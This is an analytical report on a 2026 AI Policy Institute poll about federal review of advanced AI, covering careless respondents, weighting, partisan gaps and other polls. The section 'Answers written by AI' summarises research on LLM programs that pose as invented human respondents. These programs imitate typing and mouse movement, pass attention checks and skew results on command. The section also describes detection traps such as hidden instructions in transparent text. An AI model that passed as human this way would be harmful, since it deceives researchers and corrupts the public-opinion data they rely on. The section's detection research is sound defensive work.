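The best evidence on careless or false answers comes from a November 2024 Pew Research Center test of 11,114 adults, reported in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026). Like AIPI, Pew recruited its sample through a Cint marketplace, though a different one. Pew asked about four things that almost certainly applied to none of the respondents. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 9% to have received payments in 2023 from a railroad agency that closed in 1920, 8% to have served on a rare class of icebreaker, and 6% to use a social network that Pew had invented. Altogether, 18% claimed at least one.

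These "bogus respondents", as Pew calls them, mostly want to finish quickly and collect the reward. They tend to answer yes whatever the question and to pick options near the top of a list. When Pew reversed the order of the options for half the sample, options gained an average of 7 points from being listed first. After Pew removed respondents who had failed the trap questions, the gain fell to 3 points.

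Careless respondents tend to pick the first option, which here was light-touch oversight, so the order of AIPI's options is less worrying than it first appears. The habit of saying yes is more of a problem for the earlier question, where 65% supported formal review, because "support" was both the agreeable answer and the first one listed.

The same problem may be present in AIPI's data. Of the 823 people who reported voting in 2024, 61 (7%) named a candidate other than Harris or Trump, but such candidates won only about 2% of the vote. Some of those respondents may have been clicking answers carelessly. AIPI's weighting on 2024 vote made all 61 count for much less.

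Bogus respondents might also make up 18% of AIPI's weighted sample, though that is probably pessimistic given the attention checks. If they split evenly between the two approaches, 72% of genuine respondents chose safety review and 13% chose light-touch oversight, so the published result understates the majority. If they all chose safety review, genuine support would be 61%. For genuine support to be only 50%, bogus respondents would have to make up about 36% of the sample and all choose safety review.

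Bogus answers are not always random. In Pew's sample, people who answered yes to 10 or more of 15 questions favored Trump over Harris by 30 points, regardless of which name was listed first. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, such respondents favored Biden. Mercer suggests that many of them just name the winner. This matters for AIPI because it weights on reported vote, and some of its reported Trump voters may have named the president without thinking.

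The problem is worse for some groups. Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want more of both, so the claim helps them qualify for surveys. In Pew's test, the order of the options moved answers by 11 points among people who gave their age as 18 to 29, and by 3 points among those 65 and over. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a notorious example, an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov in which one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth. The finding made international news but was almost certainly wrong.

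In AIPI's poll, support for safety review was 26 points lower among the youngest respondents than among those 65 and over. Young adults may really be less keen on review, but careless answers would also pull the youngest group toward an even split, and AIPI has published nothing that shows how much of the gap comes from such answers. Pew also found many bogus answers among Hispanic respondents, and AIPI counted each of its Hispanic respondents about twice. They chose safety review at almost the same rate as everyone else, so the total would hardly change without them.

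Pollsters can also check respondents against a voter file, a database of registered voters. Doing so would have helped AIPI confirm who votes, but Mercer found that it slightly increased error in Pew's sample because it mainly removed honest people who declined to give their names and addresses.

Opt-in polls can still be useful. In a Pew Research Center *Q&A* on polling, Courtney Kennedy, the center's vice president for methods, says that opt-in and probability polls may give similar results when the aim is to measure all adults' opinion on a topic. She warns about errors concerning young adults and rare behaviors or beliefs. A preference held by about two-thirds of voters is not rare, which is a good reason to trust the 68% more than the figures for small groups.

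### Answers written by AI

The respondents in Pew's test were mostly careless or dishonest humans. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood 2025) showed that software can fake survey responses more convincingly. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to take online surveys. For each survey, the program gave the model an invented identity, including an age, income and home state, and recorded its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitated human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

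The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Attention checks like AIPI's are therefore weak protection against anyone willing to build such a program. Westwood also showed that a short instruction could make the program skew a poll's results in a chosen direction.

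But Westwood tested what a program could do, not how often anyone does it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a single survey is far easier than staying on a commercial platform, where a fake respondent must also build up an account history and avoid systems that look for coordinated activity. They also complain that others cannot test the results because Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform with an obvious interest in the matter, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Still, they are right to distinguish what is possible from what is common.

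The newest attempt to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). It tested 12 ways of detecting AI on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents, which are programs that can operate a website by themselves. Five methods worked well, including analyzing typing patterns and hiding instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every commercial agent working from simple instructions failed at least one.

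The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On Cint Theorem, it was 11.8%, or nine of 76 respondents, so the true rate there could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 21%. AIPI used a different service from the same supplier, Cint Exchange, which the study did not cover. Some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers.

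Agents based on Westwood's approach mostly failed these tests, even with extra instructions for avoiding detection. One agent evaded detection every time, but its designer knew all the tests in advance, and it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Running it for the rewards would lose money, though someone who wanted to influence a poll might accept the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also found that suspected AI respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as considerably more acceptable than other respondents did. So automated answers might bias a poll about AI policy, though nobody knows whether they would favor or oppose government review. If 12% of AIPI's sample were automated and all of those respondents chose safety review, about 64% of the real people would still have chosen it.

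Human fraud may well be a larger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in survey-taking, in which people swap advice on getting into surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. Litman, a researcher who traced this trade, found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Such a person could answer all 35 of AIPI's questions by clicking.

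### What the YouGov study can show

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) responds to doubts about its sample by citing a validation study. It reports that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions, with identical wording and the same target population, and that the results "tracked closely across items". AIPI presents this as evidence that its method produces estimates consistent with those of an established pollster.

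The methodology section of the June 2026 report does not list the validation study's questions, dates, sample sizes or the largest difference between the two sets of results, and it does not link to the study. YouGov conducted at least two published polls for AIPI in 2023. One surveyed 1,001 voters in July, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to the AI Policy Institute's launch announcement. The other surveyed 1,118 voters in September, with a margin of 3.2 points, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* (2023). AIPI does not identify either poll as the validation study.

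Without the numbers, "closely" is vague. If one poll had a margin of error of 4.2 points and the other 3.3, chance alone could make their results differ by up to about 5 points on any question. Differences of that size would be consistent with two sound polls, but also with a real bias of a few points.

If the results did match well, that would be useful evidence that AIPI's choice of panels and weights was not producing unusual answers, and it would make deliberate distortion of the sample less likely. It would provide little evidence about errors that the two pollsters share. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, as YouGov stated in its 2024 survey for AJP Action. If people who join survey panels think differently about AI from people who don't, both polls would be wrong in the same direction and still agree. Only a comparison with a probability sample could reveal that error.

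The 2023 study is also too old to show that the June 2026 sample is reliable. AIPI now weights by 2024 presidential vote, which it could not have done in 2023. AIPI does not say whether it used Cint Exchange in 2023, and the risk from automated respondents has grown since then. The study could not have tested question 15, which AIPI wrote for the 2026 debate.

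## How far the parties agree

A result can be called bipartisan because most people in each party agree with it, or because the parties hardly differ. Question 15 meets the first definition, since Democrats chose safety review over light-touch oversight by 76% to 15%, Republicans by 64% to 24%, and independents by 63% to 23%. It is much less clear that it meets the second, because support for safety review was 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

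### The 12-point gap

Of the 1,007 people polled, the AI Policy Institute's crosstabs show 362 Democrats, 339 Republicans and 305 independents. AIPI's margin of error implies a design effect of about 1.85, which reduces the effective samples to roughly 196, 183 and 165. The margin of error is therefore about 6 points for the Democrats' 76% and about 7 points for each of the other two figures. Even at the bottom of these ranges, 70% of Democrats, 57% of Republicans and 56% of independents would still have chosen safety review, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain any of the three majorities.

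The 12-point gap between the two parties is less certain than either party's figure, because both figures contain error. Its margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24/196 + 0.64 × 0.36/183), or about 9 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 points to about 21. The gap is probably not zero, but it could be small enough to amount to agreement or large enough to be a real partisan divide. This calculation assumes that weighting affected both parties equally.

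For comparison, 81% of the Republicans in this survey and 5% of the Democrats approved of how Donald Trump was handling his job. The 12-point gap is small compared with that 76-point gap.

### When AIPI offered no alternative

Three questions earlier, when AIPI asked whether respondents supported or opposed formal review, the order of the parties was reversed. Republicans supported it by 66% to 18% and Democrats by 64% to 24%. The 2-point difference in support is not evidence that Republicans were more supportive, because the margin of error is nearly 10 points. The order also changes when respondents are grouped by how they said they voted, with 68% of Harris voters supporting formal review, compared with 64% of Trump voters.

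The change between the two questions is harder to dismiss as chance. Democratic support rose by 12 points and Republican support fell by 2, a combined shift of 14. The margin of error on that shift would be about 13 points if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, but it is smaller because someone who favors review in one question is more likely to favor it in the other. The gap by past vote also widened, from 4 points to 16.

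The eight questions about federal oversight show the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of each group that supported or chose oversight.

| No. | Oversight option | Format | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Party ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | National-security testing | Support or oppose | 56% | 65% | 56% | Republicans by 9 |
| 12 | Formal review | Support or oppose | 64% | 66% | 65% | Republicans by 2 |
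| 31 | Bill requiring safety tests | Support or oppose | 72% | 72% | 69% | Neither |
| 26 | Mandatory standards, not no regulation | Forced choice | 82% | 77% | 74% | Democrats by 5 |
| 16 | Government-led standards, not company-led | Forced choice | 67% | 61% | 57% | Democrats by 6 |
| 13 | Required review, not voluntary | Forced choice | 70% | 62% | 62% | Democrats by 8 |
| 14 | Focus on safety review, not on AI opportunity | Forced choice | 74% | 62% | 70% | Democrats by 12 |
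| 15 | Formal review, not light-touch oversight | Forced choice | 76% | 64% | 63% | Democrats by 12 |

Democrats were ahead in all five forced choices and in none of the support-or-oppose questions. One likely reason is that all three support-or-oppose questions included the objection that the government might gain too much control or influence, and none of the forced choices did. That objection would worry Democrats more while Trump is president, especially in question 12, which also mentioned White House officials.

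The alternatives offered in the questions could also explain the pattern. In most of the forced choices, rejecting oversight meant relying on AI companies, which Democrats trust less than Republicans do. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. Democrats distrusted both more than Republicans did, so their answers may have depended on which of the two they had just read about.

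The order of the questions is a third possible explanation. Democratic support rose from 56% to 76% over questions 11 to 15, while Republican support stayed between 62% and 66%. If respondents became more supportive of oversight as the poll went on, the change was mostly among Democrats. But Democratic support fell to 67% on the next question, so this effect can't fully explain the results.

The gap between the parties can also widen on other AI questions when a poll describes an alternative. When AIPI asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said it should. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a survey in which voters had to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination,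 while about six in ten Republicans chose independence.

### AIPI's claims about partisanship

The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences in the survey "negligible". It reported that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported restricting the sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and that this 11-point gap was the widest in the study.

The toplines contain five wider gaps:

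| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, against no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| Ban on local data centers, against data centers with guardrails | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Ban on local data centers, against data centers without AI rules | 63% | 49% | 14 |
| Focus on safety review, against a focus on AI opportunity | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| Formal review, against light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 |

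The difference between the 12-point and 11-point gaps means little, since each has a margin of error of about 9 points. The direction of the gaps is more important. Republicans were more supportive of restricting exports, while Democrats were the more restrictive party in all five of the wider gaps. Looking only at export controls would therefore give a misleading idea of where the parties disagree.

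The error seems to come from the report's party chart, which covers 15 measures but omits these five and required review. Export controls have the widest party gap among those 15, but AIPI repeated on its website the claim that they have the widest gap in the whole study.

The report also overstates Republican support. One chart is headed "every oversight measure tested clears 65%" among Republicans. This is correct for the eight measures in the chart, but the chart omits required review (62%), a focus on safety review (62%) and government-led standards (61%), the last of which appears in a chart one page earlier. It also omits the 64% of Republicans who chose formal review in question 15. Support for national-security testing is exactly 65%, which meets the threshold but does not exceed it. The sentence above the chart limits the claim to measures "in this set".

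Majorities of both parties favored oversight in all eight questions about federal oversight, so AIPI did not need to exaggerate their agreement. The lowest figure was 61% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. Partisan differences were negligible on some proposals, including the "off switch" (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans) and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies (68% and 70%). The parties differed more on the choice between formal review and light-touch oversight, which is the result that made the news.

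### Who the independents are

AIPI's independent column covers 305 people, including some who chose "something else" rather than "independent". After weighting, this group makes up 9% of the column.

Most of the independents and others in AIPI's poll leaned toward a party when asked, with 33% choosing the Republicans, 29% the Democrats and 38% neither. Many pollsters count people who lean toward a party as members of it. AP-NORC (2026) did so in a survey the same month, which left 456 of 3,040 adults, or 15%, in its group of independents and others. The equivalent group in AIPI's poll was 30% of the sample.

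The 63% of independents who chose safety review include people who lean toward each party and people who lean toward neither, so their answers are not independent confirmation of the parties' views by neutral voters. AIPI has not published these groups' policy answers separately. Only about 116 respondents leaned toward neither party, and a figure for them alone would have a margin of error of around 12 points.

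The independents' results are also less precise than the 7-point margin of error suggests. Of the 305 interviewed, 140 had not voted for either Trump or Harris in 2024. Weighting reduced that group from 46% of the independents to about 15%, so the other 165 people make up about 85% of the weighted result. Such uneven weighting probably raises the design effect among independents well above the 1.85 for the whole survey.

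They were more often unsure than Democrats or Republicans. On national-security testing, 23% were not sure, compared with 15% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans. On giving the government's AI testing office a permanent basis in law, 29% were not sure.

### Age, past vote and other divisions

Age divided voters more than party did. Among respondents aged 18 to 34, 53% chose safety review in question 15, compared with 67% of those aged 35 to 49, 66% of those aged 50 to 64, and 79% of those aged 65 and over. The 26-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups has a margin of error of about 11 points. The gap was almost as wide on required review, which 50% of the youngest group and 74% of the oldest preferred to voluntary review. Party makeup does not explain these gaps, because Democrats made up 39% of the youngest group and 38% of the oldest.

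The age gap in AIPI's poll may be partly a product of its sample. AIPI found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) instead found the young to be more pessimistic. In that survey of 5,119 adults, 48% of those under 30 expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those 50 and over. The questions differ, and someone can expect harm in 20 years without feeling worried now. But Pew uses a probability sample, and AIPI's youngest group may include many careless respondents. AIPI's youngest respondents were not consistently relaxed about AI either. When asked to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation at all, 64% of them chose the ban, more than in either of the two middle age groups.

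The gap was slightly wider by past vote than by party. Harris voters (77%) and Trump voters (61%) differed by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The gaps by party and past vote can differ because Trump's voters include many independents. Among people who did not vote or chose a minor candidate, 24% were not sure, compared with 14% of Trump voters and 7% of Harris voters.

Women chose safety review more often than men, by 71% to 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Men were nearly twice as likely to choose light-touch oversight (27% to 14%), and women were more often unsure. As with party, the order had been reversed when AIPI asked about formal review alone, which 69% of men and 61% of women supported. Women made up 64% of the Democrats in the weighted sample, so the shift among Democrats between the two questions may partly reflect the shift among women, or the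 reverse.

The Democratic coalition may also be divided by race. Among Black respondents, 55% supported safety review and 31% chose light-touch oversight, about twice the share of Democrats as a whole, even though 74% of the Black respondents were Democrats. Among white respondents, 71% supported safety review. That 16-point gap in support has a margin of error of about 11 points, and AIPI does not publish results for Black and white Democrats separately. If the gap is real, there is a disagreement behind the Democrats' overall figure of 76% that is at least as interesting as the one between the parties.

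### Why so many Republicans support review

Republicans usually want less regulation of business, so their 64% support needs more explaining than the Democrats' 76%. National security is a likely explanation. In AIPI's survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls, national-security testing, and cybersecurity requirements for AI developers (71% to 65%). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted among 750 Republican voters in May, found 83% concerned that hostile governments, terrorists or criminals could use advanced AI to harm Americans. It also found that 81% would let the government delay a new system's release if security experts found that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat.

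The poll's sponsor had urged the White House that same week to make testing of frontier models mandatory, Rocco wrote. AIPI's results only partly support the security explanation. Republican support for formal review was 66% in question 12, which mentioned no weapons, and 62% in question 14, which listed several. Question 14 also mentioned foreign competitors, which may have offset some of the effect of listing weapons.

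Republicans may also be more comfortable with government review while their own party runs the government. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported almost no difference between the parties in concern about AI (50% and 51%). But 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats.

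People evidently want review from a government they do not trust, which weakens this explanation. If Pew's figures hold for AIPI's respondents, at least half of Democrats both lacked confidence in the government and chose safety review. Republican support for review also exceeded both of Pew's measures of Republican trust. Republican support for caution also predates Trump's return to office. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* (2024) describes an AIPI poll from June 2024, under President Biden, in which 75% of each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" to AI. Trust probably explains Democrats' lack of enthusiasm for national-security testing better than it explains Republicans' support for it.

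Republican support does not seem to depend on Trump's endorsement either. In the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, 77% of Republicans supported government testing when the question described it as a plan Trump was considering. In a later question that did not mention him, 71% of Republicans wanted the law to require independent security testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The two proposals are not identical, so the comparison is inexact.

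A simpler explanation is that many Republicans don't trust AI companies to check themselves. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) found that 58% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats distrusted the companies to give safety enough priority, while 18% of Republicans trusted them. This explanation fits the result in question 15, where a majority of Republicans rejected reliance on company testing, though a smaller majority than among Democrats.

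Republican distrust may be weakening. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The parties have also diverged in their enthusiasm for AI, mostly because Democrats have become less enthusiastic. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reported that 26% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans were more excited than concerned about AI in January 2025. By June 2026 the figures were 14% and 23%. AIPI weighted the two samples differently, so the exact changes are uncertain, but the 12-point fall among Democrats is large enough to suggest that the parties were closer on AI in early 2025 than in June 2026, when AIPI asked about formal review.

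## What other polls found

Other pollsters also found majorities in favor of overseeing advanced AI, though their questions differed from the one the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked. Support for testing or review before release ranged from 48% to 89%. It seems to have depended mostly on who would do the reviewing and whether respondents read any argument against review.

### The closest questions

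Verasight, a survey company, polled 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, about a week after AIPI, and paid for the survey itself. It recruits its panel through random mailings to home addresses, random text messages and online targeting, so the sample is between a probability sample and an ordinary opt-in one. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 89% supported requiring companies to have independent evaluators review their most powerful systems before deployment. On a separate question, 81% supported giving the federal government the authority to block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk". A later summary, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), gives 80%, so the exact figure is probably between the two. The parties hardly differed on either proposal, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

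In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) polled only Republican voters and found that 71% supported compulsory testing. The poll helps to explain Republican support for review, but it doesn't measure how far the parties agree.

In 2025, Gallup asked a representative sample of adults who should test AI systems before release. It ran the poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 72% wanted testing by independent experts, 48% by the government and 37% by each company. These figures add up to 157%, so respondents could evidently give more than one answer.

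| Poll | Dates | Sample | Proposal or question | Overall result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in panels | Formal government review, against light-touch oversight | 68% to 20%, 12% not sure | 76% | 64% |
| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026 | 1,690 adults, mixed recruitment | Independent review before deployment | 89% to 12% (rounded) | 91% | 87% |
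| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026 | 1,690 adults, mixed recruitment | Federal authority to block a risky system | 81% to 19% | 83% | 80% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | May 8–10, 2026 | 750 Republican voters, polled by Morning Consult | Independent testing required by law, against voluntary company testing or no standards | 71%, against 17% and 12% | Not polled | 71% |
| Vigers and Lall | 2025 | US adults, nationally representative | Who should test systems before release | Experts 72%, government 48%, companies 37% | Not given | Not given |

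Gallup's 48% is the least favorable result for government review, and it qualifies AIPI's 68% more than any other figure in the table. AIPI asked people to choose between the government and the companies. Gallup also listed independent experts, and fewer than half of respondents named the government, even though they could name both. Some of AIPI's 68% may therefore have wanted outside review without particularly wanting the government to do it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI.

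AIPI's poll left open whether the government could block a model's release, which the Verasight and ARI polls help address. Verasight's respondents supported a power to block, and 81% of ARI's Republican voters would let the government delay a release. But both questions were about cases where someone had already found a danger. It is much easier to support stopping a system that experts consider dangerous than holding back every advanced system until the government approves it.

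### Why Verasight's figures are so high

Verasight's question on regulations offered four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, and the published percentages include no "not sure" responses. AIPI offered "not sure" as an answer, and 12% chose it. Of the 88% who picked a side, 77% preferred safety review (68% of all respondents). This is close to Verasight's 81% for a power to block, although unsure respondents might split differently from the others if pressed to choose.

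Many of Verasight's respondents probably had no firm view. Three other questions let them say so, and 33%, 35% and 56% did. The 56% came from a question about whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a model the two were then in dispute over.

The missing option can't account for the whole difference, though. When ARI asked Republican voters about compulsory third-party audits of advanced AI companies, it let them answer "unsure", and only 8% did, while 85% supported the audits. That is almost the same as the 87% of Republicans who supported independent review in Verasight's survey. Neither question included an argument against the proposal, whereas AIPI's question on formal review alone did, and support was 65%.

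The word "independent" probably raised support too. Verasight's respondents were 8 points more favorable to independent review than to a federal power to block, and both proposals appeared in the same list with the same answer options.

### Costs and competition with China

Several pollsters asked people to weigh safety or regulation against faster progress. These questions are less specific than AIPI's, but they test whether people still support caution when it means slower progress.

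*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters randomly selected from a national voter file. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), from five months earlier, reports a Fox News poll in which the answer choice for faster development mentioned China. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) covers an August survey. *Trump and AI* (2026), a single page with no sponsor listed, gives results from an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16.

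| Poll | Date | More cautious option | Faster option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025 | Maintain safety and security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9%, 11% unsure |
| Balara | December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
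| Balara | May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Rutgers | August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |
| *Trump and AI* | September 2026 | Prioritize safety | Prioritize innovation | 76% to 12%, 11% not sure |

The Rutgers result is the lowest, most likely because of the word "strictly". People can favor the public interest over innovation without picturing a particular rule, but supporting strict regulation is a firmer commitment. Gallup worded the trade-off most fairly, since each option includes a drawback. However, its question refers to "maintaining" rules, which implies that rules already exist, without specifying which ones.

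Mentioning China seems to make little difference to people's answers. The Fox News polls found almost the same split whether or not the question mentioned China, although the two questions differed in other ways. In the Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but most preferred to keep the rules when they had to choose. Verasight found that 25% were very concerned about falling behind China, compared with 51% about AI being used in large cyberattacks and 46% about AI that humans could no longer control.

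The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes respondents as receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored all five domestic proposals they considered.

The weakness of all this evidence is that the downsides are vague. Respondents read about slower development or less innovation, but not about specific effects of a review, such as a six-month delay to a useful medical tool or higher software prices. Bold Decision's poll on California's SB 1047 did give figures for the downsides, but it was too one-sided to show how many people would change their minds after a fair account of a review's possible downsides.

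### Who paid for the polls

Groups that want more regulation paid for several of these surveys, and their influence is easiest to see in the questions. In the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, 29% of Republican voters chose either voluntary testing by companies or no testing standards. Two questions later, the group asked how the government should approach "risky AI systems". The options were a mandatory safety review like the FDA's (50%), mandatory government approval before release (41%) and "neither" (9%).

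At least 20% of the sample must therefore not have chosen compulsory testing in the first question but then chosen compulsory government review or approval in the second. The second question offered no milder policy, only "neither". Adding 50 to 41 to claim that 91% of Republicans want government review would be badly misleading.

The same poll asked Republicans to choose between remarks by two Trump officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had said "We've got to let the private sector cook", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised to make sure things stayed safe. Republicans preferred Bessent's remark by 71% to 12%. The question compared slogans, so it is hard to learn anything from it about what Republicans would want a review to do.

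A sponsor's aims do not reliably predict its poll results, however. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress. Half of the 1,502 registered voters polled thought AI was moving too fast. The Associated Press and the research center NORC, which do not campaign on AI, found that 64% of adults thought so the same month. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which prioritizes competitiveness, as its name suggests, paid for the survey in which 80% preferred to keep safety rules.

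The news outlet Transformer commissioned the AIPI poll in which 73% of respondents wanted a government board to approve models before deployment. Transformer discloses in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, is a donor to its publisher. A donation does not make the poll wrong, but it would be a mistake to count Transformer and AIPI as two independent sources.

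Support for the strictest policies depends especially heavily on which other options a poll offers, as AIPI's questions about banning more powerful AI showed. In September, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of voters supported a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

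A politician's name may also change the answers. Verasight randomly divided its respondents into two halves and asked both about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support was 69% when the question attributed the proposal to "a Senator" and 64% when it named Senator Bernie Sanders. That difference could be chance, since its margin of error is about 5 points. The difference was larger among Republicans, whose support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. Naming President Trump in ARI's question may likewise have affected the 77% support for government testing in that poll.

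### Party and age in other samples

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel between June 16 and July 19. Its sample is better than AIPI's for measuring what all adults think, but its question was broader. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% answered "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". The 68% matches AIPI's figure only by coincidence. Someone could answer "too little" because they want privacy rules or protection for workers, without wanting the government to review models before release.

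In Annenberg's poll, 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. That 22-point gap between the parties compares with 12 points in AIPI's question 15 and 6 points (83% to 77%) in the Fox News poll, where voters chose between the public interest and innovation. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done so far, which in the summer of 2026 meant judging the Trump administration. Republicans could want careful oversight of AI and still hesitate to say that their own side had neglected it.

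These surveys also bear on whether the 26-point age gap in AIPI's poll is real or partly the result of careless clicking. The Fox News poll found a similar gap on protecting the public interest, with 66% of voters under 30 in favor and 88% of those 65 and over. Nearly three-quarters of its respondents spoke to a live interviewer by telephone, so careless clicking is unlikely to explain that gap. In Verasight's survey, support for independent review rose from 84% in the youngest group to 94% in the oldest.

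Annenberg found no such pattern. Among adults under 30, 74% thought the government had done too little, compared with 70% of those 65 and over, a difference well within the margin of error. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI in 2026. So younger people do not seem content with AI or with the government's record on it. But they may be less willing than older people to give up innovation for safety, a tradeoff that was part of the Fox News and AIPI questions but not Annenberg's.

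### What changed over time

Annenberg tracked opinion on regulation by asking a question twice with identical wording, first between February 17 and March 20, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and again in the summer, after the June 2 order. The share who answered "too little" rose from 65% to 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so opinion may not have changed.

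Most respondents took part in both waves, which allows a more sensitive test. Among these 1,241 people, the average rise was 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1, just short of a clear increase. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain, so the survey could detect larger changes. The spring's news about dangerous models seems to have had no comparable effect on opinions of regulation, perhaps because most people already wanted more of it.

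Navigator Research also repeated a question, and found that the share of people who wanted more regulation of AI rose six points from December 2025 to 66% in October 2026, when 12% wanted less. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, that rise would be slightly more than chance usually produces. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) described support in December as similar regardless of party. In October, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation.

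Other polls from the autumn cannot show a change since June, because their questions were different from the earlier ones. They do show that most people still wanted regulation as the midterm elections approached:

- In a survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. This was the poll by the Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC), which used a probability-based panel.
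- Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations, as Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported on October 7.
- In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).
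- Nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation in a September poll described in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.

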